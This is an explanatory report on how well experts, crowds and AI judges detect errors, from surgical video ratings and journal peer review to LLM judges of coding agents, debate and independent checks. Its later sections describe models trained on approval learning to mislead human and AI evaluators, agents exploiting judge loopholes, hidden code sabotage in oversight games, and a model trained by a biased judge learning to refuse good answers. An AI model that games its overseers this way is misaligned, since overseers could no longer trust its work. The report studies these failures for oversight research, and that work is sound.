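UroToday's *Technical Skill Assessment of Surgeons Performing Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy* (2017), a conference report, describes a study that compared crowd workers' ratings of surgeons with the records of 2,256 patients. The 285 workers rated 29 surgeons on one stage of the operation, rejoining the bladder and the urethra. The highest-rated surgeons' patients were less likely than the lowest-rated surgeons' to return to hospital or need their catheter replaced, but no less likely to lose too much blood. The report doesn't give the rates of these outcomes or show whether ratings by surgeons would have predicted them better.

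### When the operation is harder

Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues (2023) compared expert and lay reviewers more directly in *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy*. They made 64 clips from videos of eight keyhole operations to remove the oesophagus. Two specialists and more than 30 crowd workers rated general skills in each clip, such as how efficiently the surgeon worked and how carefully they handled tissue. The specialists also scored the full videos with a detailed tool designed for this operation. The table shows how each group's total ratings correlated with other measures.

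| Compared with | Specialists' ratings | Crowd workers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Blood loss | −0.81 | −0.39 |
| Length of operation | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| Surgical team's experience | −0.09 | 0.29 |
| Specialists' detailed scores | 0.76 | 0.19 |

A negative correlation with blood loss means patients bled less in higher-rated operations. The specialists' ratings followed blood loss more closely, but with only eight operations, the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The specialists may also have seen the bleeding on the video and rated the surgeon lower because of it. Oddly, the researchers treated the −0.81 correlation as evidence against the rating scale because it was stronger than the −0.3 to −0.7 they had predicted. The last row makes the specialists look better than it should because the same people gave both sets of scores.

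Three researchers who worked on the 2022 review later ran a test in which lay people did badly. In *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, Olsen, Konge and colleagues (2023) showed five-minute clips of simulated prostate operations to 149 volunteers from a Danish patients' association. The clips came from 15 surgeons: five who had never performed robotic surgery, five with experience of other robotic operations, and five who regularly did this one. After each clip, the volunteers said whether they would trust the surgeon to operate on them. They said yes 49% of the time for the novices and 52% for the most experienced group, but the difference was not significant.

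Two experienced surgeons who rated the same clips could tell the novices from the most experienced group, but couldn't reliably tell the middle group from either. The surgeons had practised rating together beforehand, while the volunteers had received only an explanation, so the practice may account for some of the surgeons' advantage. A general medical background didn't help, as the 25 volunteers with health-care training, such as nurses, gave ratings slightly further from the surgeons' than the other volunteers did.

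Olsen and colleagues suggest that crowds judged better in earlier studies because the tasks were simple, such as moving pegs, and the novices performing them were obviously worse than the experts. A real complication or a change of plan is harder to interpret.

Experts can also disagree among themselves. In *Crowdsourced assessment of ureteroscopy with laser lithotripsy video feed*, five specialists rated 30 videos of surgeons breaking up stones with a laser, and their overall scores showed almost no agreement. The crowd did no better, giving lower scores to more senior trainees. In *Crowdsourcing assessment of surgeon dissection of renal artery*, the experts' ratings were again inconsistent, but the crowd's ratings still correlated with them at 0.82. This is possible because averaging cancels out many individual errors, a benefit that a company doesn't get if it relies on one expert's opinion.

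### Errors planted in scientific papers

Journal reviewers are in a similar position to transcript readers because they judge research from the researchers' own account of it. *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (Godlee, 1998) describes a trial in which a medical journal added eight weaknesses to a paper it had accepted and sent it to 420 of its reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses each. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports helped.

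Reviewers may have noticed more than they wrote down. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one recalled telling the journal that the paper was unpublishable, listing three fatal flaws and offering a fuller list. The trial would have counted only those three, even though the reviewer's verdict was right.

In a larger trial at the same journal, the *BMJ*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*) sent 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of them between papers, either in person or with a self-taught package, made only a slight difference. Reviewers most often found biased randomisation, a flawed method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection spotted it, compared with fewer than 40%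 of the others.

Neither trial included lay readers, who might have found even fewer errors. The results show that specialists can miss serious errors, but they can't show how much specialist knowledge helps.

### Beginners with a checklist

Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, compared beginners with journals' usual reviewers. The beginners were 119 junior researchers and clinicians who had never reviewed a clinical trial. After a short online course, each used a checklist to look for missing information in one manuscript, such as how the trial had assigned patients to treatments. They also checked whether the trial's main outcome had changed since its registration. Chauvin and colleagues judged the beginners' answers and the journals' existing reviews against the answers of pairs of specialists in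 assessing trials.

| | Beginners with checklist | Journals' usual reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information caught | 86% | 20% |
| False alarms about missing information | 39% | 23% |
| Changed main outcome caught | 61% | 11% |
| False alarms about a changed outcome | 23% | 2% |

The usual reviewers complained about missing information slightly more often when it was adequately reported than when it wasn't. An editor therefore couldn't have used their complaints to predict whether the specialists would find a serious gap. Some of the false alarms may have been about real but smaller gaps, because the specialists counted only omissions that would hinder a later review of the evidence.

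The beginners had one narrow job and a checklist, while the usual reviewers had to assess the whole paper and hadn't been asked to check these items. The result therefore doesn't mean that beginners are better reviewers. Experienced reviewers with the same checklist might have done better still.

*The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) also found that experience did little to predict who wrote good reviews. Editors at an emergency medicine journal had scored 2,856 reviews by 306 reviewers. Callaham and Tercier tried to predict the scores from characteristics such as academic rank, grants and training in statistics. Their models had AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.53, barely better than guessing. If anything, reviewers who had finished their training within the past ten years did slightly better. The journal had already stopped using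 people who regularly wrote poor reviews, which would have hidden some of the benefit of training. The scores were also editors' opinions of the reviews, not counts of the errors found.

### Security flaws in code

A 2013 experiment on code review also found that more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Researchers paid 30 developers to search a small web application for security flaws. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, including one that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query, and no developer found all seven.

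Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. Some of them may simply have reported flaws more readily, like the small model in Mohammadi's experiment that flagged nearly every run.

A developer can miss a flaw because they don't know about it or because they aren't looking for it. Another experiment distinguished these causes by telling developers that the code they had just reviewed contained a vulnerability. Many who had missed it then found it, which suggests that they had the knowledge but hadn't applied it. Sixty participants still couldn't find it.

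### Experts checking an AI judge

Experts increasingly review a model's verdict along with the work. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as accuracy and pacing. The raters then saw an AI judge's scores and explanations, said how much they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. The researchers had deliberately changed 26 of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong but did not tell them about the altered scores.

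The raters disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. These errors should have been easier to catch than many real ones, because the researchers planted only errors that a rater could check from the video alone.

The raters changed their own scores only 21% of the time when they saw a planted error, and 17% of the time when the AI was correct. The low rate for planted errors is partly a good sign, because the raters had already scored the videos themselves and were often right to keep their scores when the AI was wrong. Their average error on the unaltered items fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's scores, but some of that improvement may have come from scoring the videos a second time, since no group rescored them without the AI.

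The AI also caught a real mistake that all 12 raters had missed. A video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, said that DNA is copied during the first phase of division, but it is copied before division begins. The raters' teaching experience qualified them to assess the pacing but not the biology, and one admitted to not knowing enough biology to judge.

Every figure for the size of the raters' errors depends on a reference that one researcher set after reading the AI's comments. With references made without the AI's input, the improvement was smaller, between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

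### Scientists comparing human and AI reviews

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared expert reviewers with language models on 82 papers published in *Nature* and related journals. They split the journals' original reviews and new reviews by three models into 2,960 criticisms. Forty-five scientists in matching fields spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence.

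GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure combining all three, compared with 48.2% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored about the same as that reviewer. The models made more incorrect criticisms than the highest-rated human reviewers, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the models' criticisms raised issues no human reviewer had mentioned.

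The format gave the models an advantage. They could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged almost nine, so the models could leave out their weaker points. The models also had to attach quotations as evidence, which the scientists then assessed. But comparing a model with whichever human reviewer scored highest on each paper favours the humans.

The models' mistakes often came from a lack of knowledge about a subfield's conventions, the kind of knowledge Collins acquired by talking with gravitational-wave physicists. The models also lost track of material in long papers and exaggerated minor problems. Their criticisms overlapped by 21% for pairs of models, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers, so a second model would add fewer new points than a second person.

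The standard of comparison here is other experts' opinion, which can vary a great deal. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments in which the AI conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein offered a way to tell which experts to trust. Kahneman had documented errors in judgement, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure. They agreed that skilled intuition is recognition, in which the expert notices a cue and remembers what usually follows it. People can learn this only if the environment is regular enough for the cues to predict the outcome and they have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighting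 meets these conditions fairly well, while long-range political forecasting doesn't. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor sign of accuracy, because people can feel sure without having had the chance to learn.

Surgery fits the theory well. A surgeon who handles tissue roughly may see it bleed within seconds, and learns about many complications within days. Surgeons can draw on years of such feedback when they rate a colleague's video. Their ratings best predicted outcomes that surgeons see soon after operating, such as complications and repeat operations. The ratings did not predict weight loss a year later, which depends on much besides the operation. But the specialists who disagreed about the laser videos presumably also had plenty of feedback from their own operations. The videos may not have shown the cues they normally use.

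Journal reviewers get much worse feedback. The cues can be reliable, since a flawed method of randomisation is a fault in any trial, but a reviewer who misses it may never find out. Developers who overlook a security flaw may also hear nothing unless someone exploits it. This could explain why years of experience made so little difference in both fields. Chauvin and colleagues' beginners, by contrast, received detailed feedback on every practice example in their course. They also had the checklist in front of them, so the study can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the checklist.

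The virologists' forecasts also fit, because virologists rarely see untrained people attempt their work unaided. Maintainers are a mixed case. They have to maintain the code they merge, so they eventually learn which kinds cause trouble, though this may take months. That is some reason to take them seriously when they reject patches that pass the tests.

These explanations came after the results, so they support the theory less than successful predictions would. The theory is also about intuition, but a reviewer can find an unfamiliar kind of error by working through the argument step by step. A better test would be to plant errors in reviewers' ordinary work, promptly tell half of them what they had missed, and see whether that half improved.

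Like journal reviewers, overseers who approve agents' transcripts may not find out when they are wrong. If nobody checks the database, an overseer could approve thousands of refunds without learning that some never reached the customer. With practice, the overseer would become faster and probably more confident, but not necessarily more accurate. Judging is harder still when the model was trained to win the overseer's approval. An employer could provide feedback by checking a sample of approved runs and telling the overseer the same day which ones had failed.

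## Do judges make more mistakes as agents improve?

Companies often test a judge on one version of an agent and keep it for the next, but the old test may no longer apply. A better agent's failures may be subtler, and an agent trained on a judge's approval may learn to produce work that only looks good. Judges do seem to accept a larger share of a stronger agent's failures. This doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes overall, because a stronger agent also fails less often, but it can badly distort a comparison between two versions.

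### Stronger agents' failures are harder to spot

The most controlled evidence comes from short problems with known answers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model then judged solutions by all 15 without seeing the correct answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the drop is unlikely to be explained by stronger models making their mistakes on harder problems.

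The weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to see. A strong model was more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. When the researchers had another model look for surface errors like self-contradiction, it found fewer in the stronger models' solutions.

Harder problems caused a different kind of mistake, in which judges rejected correct solutions more often. This was partly because judges worked out their own answer and got it wrong, an error found in 39% of the false rejections in the hard group. If developers give better agents harder work, judges may reject more correct solutions.

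Li found a similar pattern in coding. The main analysis covers 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified that ran different models in the same simple agent program. Each submission fixed between 20% and 78% of 250 reported problems. Three judges (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol) read each problem report and patch, but not the agent's transcript or the tests.

Strong and weak agents fail on different problems, so Li compared each agent's failed patches with other agents' failed patches for the same problem. In this comparison, judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents at a rate 21 to 26 percentage points higher than those from the weaker half. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the judges' false acceptance of its patches averaged 0.82. Judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' good patches, but the increase was smaller, so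 they were worse at telling good patches from bad ones when the agents were stronger.

A follow-up on eight configurations of another agent program, OpenHands, gave an average correlation of 0.94. This shows that the pattern extends to other agents, but the follow-up used the same 250 problems, so it did not test whether the pattern extends to other tasks.

Both results are observational, and the agents differed in ways other than capability, such as release date and computing budget. The labels came from tests, which sometimes reject good patches. If the tests rejected good patches from strong agents more often, the judges would look too lenient towards those agents. To check, Li gave GPT-5.5 the maintainers' fix and 175 patches that had failed the tests but that most judges had accepted. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the test result for 41 of them (23%), but no more often for strong agents than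 for weak ones. However, GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and a human review of 489 patches was still pending.

Nobody yet knows why the stronger agents' failed patches are more convincing. The agents' closing messages can't be the reason, because the judges in this analysis never saw them. There is also evidence against the explanation that strong agents' failures are near misses. Li expected judges to accept more failed patches on problems that other agents had solved, where near misses seem likelier, but false acceptance fell by 38 to 48 points as the share of other agents that solved the problem went from none to all.

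Evidence from other kinds of work is more limited. In AgentRewardBench's website tasks, judges accepted the strongest agent's failures about 5 percentage points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, and the weakest agent's about 7 points less often. With only four agents, this could be due to chance. In τ-bench's customer-service tasks, three of four judges were 17 to 23 points more likely to accept a failed conversation by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than one by GPT-4o, the weaker agent. The fourth judge, GPT-6 Sol, was slightly more likely to accept GPT-4o's failures.

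*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated that of stronger ones. A judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, and presumably rejects correct answers that it doesn't know. It can therefore miss most of a strong model's errors and still score the model too low, because the few wrong answers it accepts can be outnumbered by the correct ones it rejects.

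### A small upgrade can look like a big one

Suppose an agent's true success rate rises from 60% to 62%. The judge accepts 90% of successful runs from both versions, but it accepts 20% of the old version's failures and 40% of the new one's.

| Share of all runs | Old version | New version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success | 60% | 62% | 2 points |
| Good runs accepted | 54% | 55.8% | |
| Failed runs accepted | 8% | 15.2% | |
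| Judged success | 62% | 71% | 9 points |
| Judged success, corrected with old error rates | 60% | 72.9% | 12.9 points |

A 2-point gain looks like a 9-point gain. The company also accepts almost twice as many failures as before, even though the new agent fails slightly less often.

The last row uses a standard correction from medical testing:

estimated success = (judged success − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

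With the old version's error rates, the corrected estimate for the new version is (0.71 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) ≈ 0.73, which is further from the true value than the uncorrected 0.71. The denominator, Youden's index, is 0.70 here. Dividing by it restores real differences that the judge's errors have shrunk, but it also enlarges any error caused by a change in the judge's error rates. With the new version's own false acceptance rate, the formula gives the correct value, (0.71 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.62.

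Li tested this correction on 20 pairs of older and newer coding agents with three judges, making 60 comparisons. Without it, the judged gain differed from the gain measured by tests by 3.8 points on average. Correcting with the older agent's error rates increased the average error to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse.

The correction increased errors so much partly because the judges were poor at this task. Their median Youden's indices were between 0.19 and 0.38, so the formula typically multiplied errors by about three to five. Random noise accounts for some of the increase. In simulations where the judge's errors didn't depend on the agent, the correction still made the average error about 1.7 times as large, compared with 5.2 times in the real data. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding before it finished. On the cases it completed, the correction raised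 its error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

The judges ranked the 35 agents fairly well overall, but ranking many agents is easier than measuring one upgrade. In 8 of the 60 comparisons, a judge's verdicts showed a statistically significant improvement but the test results did not. For example, a new configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.4 points lower than the old one on the tests, but two judges rated it 8 and 10 points higher. Some of the eight improvements may have been real, since the newer version also scored higher on the tests in six of those comparisons, though not by enough to rule out chance.

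A judge can also pick the wrong agent. On τ-bench's retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 9 points more often than GPT-4o according to the database check, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put GPT-4o 18 points ahead. Part of the reason is that the policy forbids calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. GPT-6 Sol enforced this rule, but the database check ignores it. Claude broke it in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. A company that cares about the rule might agree with the judge, so it has to decide what counts as success before it compares agents.

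Li recommends labelling current outputs from both versions. The developer picks tasks at random, checks both versions' work on each one, and compares the results. The judge's verdicts on the remaining tasks can make the estimated difference slightly more precise. With 80 labelled tasks, its 95% interval was 14.9 points wide without the judge's verdicts and 14.2 with them.

Detecting small gains takes many more labels. Suppose the benchmark has 500 tasks and the two versions of the agent get different results on a quarter of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain, a developer would need to label about 305 tasks, or 276 with help from a fairly informative judge. The judge is more useful for deciding which upgrades are worth this much labeling.

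### When an agent trains on approval

Commercial models may have been trained on approval from people or judges, so some of Li's effect could come from that training and not from capability alone. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people approve of. An automatic scorer usually rates the answers instead of people, because asking people about every answer would cost too much.

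Wen and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They rewarded story answers using two scorers based on human ratings, one task-specific and one general. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. After training, the models were correct only slightly more often, but people accepted more of their wrong answers.

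| Task | False acceptance before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific scorer | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general scorer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reviewers were 35 freelancers, who had three minutes for each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the increase. Its wrong programs often passed all of these tests and were harder to read. On the story questions, the trained model argued consistently and invented more believable evidence, while the untrained model sometimes defended one answer and ended up arguing for the other.

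In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that ordinary training would have this effect. They examined the code and found that it never gave the scorers the stories. It gave the model being trained only the beginning of each story, which in 86 to 88% of cases wasn't enough to determine the answer. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. On the programming task, the setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

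Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with the general scorer, a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained approval at the expense of correctness. They also tested the newer model with the stories shortened and hidden from the scorer, as in the original setup. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the model still did not gain approval at the expense of correctness. The original result may therefore depend on the particular model as well as on the missing text.

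Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human reviewers often lack the full text too. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. People did accept more of those trained models' errors, but the experiment is weak evidence about how often normal training causes this. It suggests the danger is greatest when the model can't easily learn to do the task and the scorer can't check the result.

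Later work with LLM judges supports this. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model answer school mathematics problems, judge its answers without an answer key, and train on its verdicts. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the model's acceptance rate wasn't inflated.

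Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted wrong answers more often. False acceptance rose from 48 to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76 to 92% for a Gemma judge. It rose from 44 to 55% even for a panel that accepted an answer only when three different judges agreed.

Accuracy was so low because the setup kept the model from writing out its reasoning. When the model could reason, it started out about 84% correct, and after training the judge overstated its accuracy by only about 9 points. A judge can't overstate accuracy by more than the share of answers that are wrong, so the maximum overstatement is smaller when a model is already good at a task.

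False acceptance fell from 72% to 1% when the judge had to commit to its own answer before assessing the model's answer. This worked because the judge could solve nearly all the problems itself. It would help much less in judging whether an agent issued a refund, because the judge can't tell from the conversation whether the payment went through.

A stronger judge may not reveal the problem either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then used the small judges to train other models. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the trained models' scores rose with those judges but eventually fell with gpt-oss-120b, which revealed the problem. When the small judges reasoned first, the trained models scored well with gpt-oss-120b too, but Liu and colleagues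 found that the trained models did so by misleading it. One of these models, with only 8 billion parameters, also misled GPT-4.1, which preferred its creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

Agents can exploit a judge's weakness only after they come across it, so some go unexploited. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) gave a judge a deliberate loophole. In one training run, a model began to exploit it after the judge had accepted about 300 answers that fit the loophole. In another, the model produced only five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit it. A developer could therefore look for errors that an agent already makes fairly often and that the judge accepts.

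False rejections can also shape what an agent learns. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that if a judge consistently rejects a certain kind of good answer, the model it trains learns to refuse. Adding more judges doesn't fix this if they reject that kind of answer too.

### Can better judges keep up?

If agents improve, developers can use better judges too. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that judges are more accurate on questions they can answer correctly themselves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that models that solve more problems are generally better judges. But on hard mathematics problems, the average of the judges' accuracy on right solutions and their accuracy on wrong ones levelled off at about 65%. When the solutions came from strong models, GPT-4o was little better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B at filtering out errors.

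Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how well models oversee more capable ones. They had models play four games in which one model oversees another that is trying to win by deception or persuasion, and they measured the models' general ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the overseen model was rated 400 points higher, a gap at which the stronger chess player should win about ten games in eleven.

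| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the culprit in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a fault deliberately hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

These estimates already allow for intermediate steps, in which each overseer supervises a slightly stronger model that then becomes the next overseer. Even the figure for debate isn't reassuring, because a judge guessing between two sides would be right half the time.

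The rates differ because capability helps the two sides by different amounts. In the debate game, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters had no more success against them. In the coding game, capability helped attackers more than overseers. But the stronger attackers won mostly because their sabotaged code worked as planned more often, and the code that worked was no better hidden than weaker attackers' code. This differs from Li's finding, perhaps because Engels and colleagues told their attackers to plant a fault, while Li's agents were trying to write correct code.

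A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared successive versions of judges on sets of paired answers. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on one set, but successive releases of another model, MiniMax, never differed by more than about 2 points. A developer who upgrades the judge and the agent together also can't tell which upgrade changed the score.

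Developers can also retrain a judge as agents change. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* found that most judges trained on older models' answers had trouble judging newer models' answers, while judges trained on newer answers judged older ones fairly well. Updating a judge continually gave more balanced results than training it only on weak or only on strong models' answers. Each update needs reliable labels for the newest agent's work, and the old judge can't supply them.

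## What helps a reviewer more, better arguments or independent checks?

A developer who can't get a better judge can help the current one. Another model can criticise the agent's work, or two models can debate it in front of the judge. Or the developer can run an independent check, such as a software test or a database query, and show the judge the result. Critics and debates help some judges find mistakes in work they can see in full, but they can't supply a fact that no participant has. A test result that settles the question can make even a small model a reliable judge. But models aren't yet good at writing such tests, and weak tests have helped very little.

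### Early experiments with critics and debate

Researchers often test this kind of help by sandwiching, a method that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task on which a model knows more than a non-expert but an expert can still mark the answers. The non-expert does the task with the model's help, and the researchers compare the results with the expert's. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model answered questions better than either did alone, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025). Others have found that the benefit depends heavily on the task.

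Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides which is right. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three experiments from 2023 and 2024, including one by Kenton and colleagues. In these experiments, judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate. The researchers had assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Human judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

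*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives two reasons why such results may overstate the benefit of debate. One is that a consultant that has to defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen is a weak baseline. The other is that in some experiments the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't, so debate helped partly by passing on evidence. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Kenton and colleagues also found smaller gains when they extended these tests to mathematics, code and logic.

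Criticism can help a reviewer even when no opponent answers it. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues found that models' criticism helped people find bugs in model-written code, but some of the reported bugs weren't real. Farrag notes that longer critiques can contain more invented defects or give too much space to trivial ones.

### When a critic is worth listening to

Elasky and colleagues tested a form of debate that uses less compute on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposes an answer and argues for it, and a second copy of the model, the critic, agrees or disagrees. Neither copy has to argue against its own assessment. A weaker model then judges the answer. In the comparison, the strong model argues for its answer without a critic. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for correct and incorrect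 answers.

| Strong model | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. In the three pairs that improved, false acceptance fell by 7 to 10 points and false rejection hardly changed. The critic typically gave the judge something specific to examine, such as an input that would make the program fail.

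Elasky and colleagues think debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. Neither condition held in the two pairs that showed no gain. In a sample of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts, the model had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82% of them without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

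The judges that benefited ended up within three points of the critic's own accuracy, so a company that trusted the critic could skip the judge and lose little. The reason to keep a judge is that the company may not trust the critic, which is the same model that wrote the answer. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the pairs that improved, the judge reached the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases when it saw only the opening statements, so a single critique would be enough.

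Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs of models are too few to establish the two conditions firmly. The tasks also suit debate, because the judge has the whole problem and answer and can in principle work out whether the answer is right.

People may gain more from debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people and models judged debates about 10 scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped people overcome mistaken prior beliefs, especially those who were less confident in their first answer. Its effect on the weaker models ranged from significant improvement to lower accuracy.

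### A fact that neither debater has

Suppose two models debate one of the shop's dropped refunds with only the transcript to go on. Whatever they say about it, they would have been just as likely to say about a successful refund with the same transcript. If the judge also sees only the transcript, *T*, and the arguments, it is equally likely to reject either refund:

P(reject | *T*, refund failed) = P(reject | *T*, refund arrived)

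Better debaters or more rounds can't change this, because every argument comes from the same transcript.

A debater with access to the payment records could quote the missing entry. The lookup would then settle the question, and the judge would only need to know that the quotation is genuine. A critic without access can still point out that nobody has confirmed the payment, so the shop knows what to look up.

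### Turning an objection into a check

A reviewer's objection to a program can also lead to a check. Jin and Chen built a filter that tests a reviewer's rejections. When a reviewer rejects a program and proposes a fix, the filter runs the original and fixed programs on the available tests and on inputs written by another model. It overturns the rejection if the two programs behave the same, or if the fixed one fails where the original works.

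In Farrag's replication, reviewers rejected supposedly correct Python programs 195 times, and the filter overturned 62 of those rejections. It also overturned 11 correct rejections, raising false acceptance from 0.8% to 1.2%. The filter worked about as well with only the written requirement's examples as with hidden tests, so a developer could use it on new code.

In 82 other cases, the original and the fix gave different outputs. Farrag compared these outputs with the written requirement, which supported the fix in 57 cases and the original in 2. Running both versions let Farrag resolve disagreements that the reviewer's explanation alone had left open.

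OpenAI's work on code review has moved in this direction too. Maja Trębacz, who co-wrote McAleese and colleagues' 2024 paper on critics, later reported in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that the company's automatic reviewer does much better when it can read the whole project than when it sees only the change. According to OpenAI, the reviewer finds more faults, and more of its objections are right, when it can search the project and run code.

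The reviewer examines every change proposed inside the company, and over 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive, but these reactions don't show how many faults it misses. Trębacz warns that developers may rely on it too much and that models may learn to game its checks.

### Three kinds of evidence

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, kept the reviewers the same and changed the evidence they saw. Their study covers 411 runs by coding agents, along with 101 cases built for the purpose. They distinguish three kinds of evidence:

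- **Testimony** is the agent's own text, such as its summary or the test output in its transcript.
- **Structured evidence** consists of organised but unchecked notes. A program picks out the changed code, lists the requirements and suggests what might be missing.
- **Grounded evidence** is backed by a check that the review system ran itself, such as a test.

They call a disputed requirement groundable if the reviewer can use an independent check to determine whether the work meets it. This depends on the reviewer's access as well as on the question. For example, the question of whether a refund exists becomes groundable once the shop lets the reviewer query its payment records.

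The main set contains 154 runs by GPT-5.4 on problems from open-source Python projects. Of these, 101 failed the projects' official tests. In 76 of the failed runs, the patch left out something it needed, such as a case it should have handled. Another 9 patches broke something that had worked, and 16 runs changed no code.

One of the omissions was in Django. A developer using Django can search for records with an empty field by adding `__isnull=True` to a query. A bug report asked Django to reject any value here other than `True` or `False`. The agent added a guard with this condition, where `self.rhs` is the value supplied:

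`self.rhs not in (True, False)`

The guard is meant to reject the value when this condition is true. It correctly rejects text such as `"yes"`, which equals neither `True` nor `False`. But Python treats the integer 1 as equal to `True`, so `1 not in (True, False)` is false and the guard lets 1 through. Checking the value's type would have caught it.

The agent had changed the right part of the code and added its own test, so the patch looked finished, but it failed the official test. A reviewer given only the full transcript mostly answered "uncertain". When it also had the official test result, it consistently rejected the patch.

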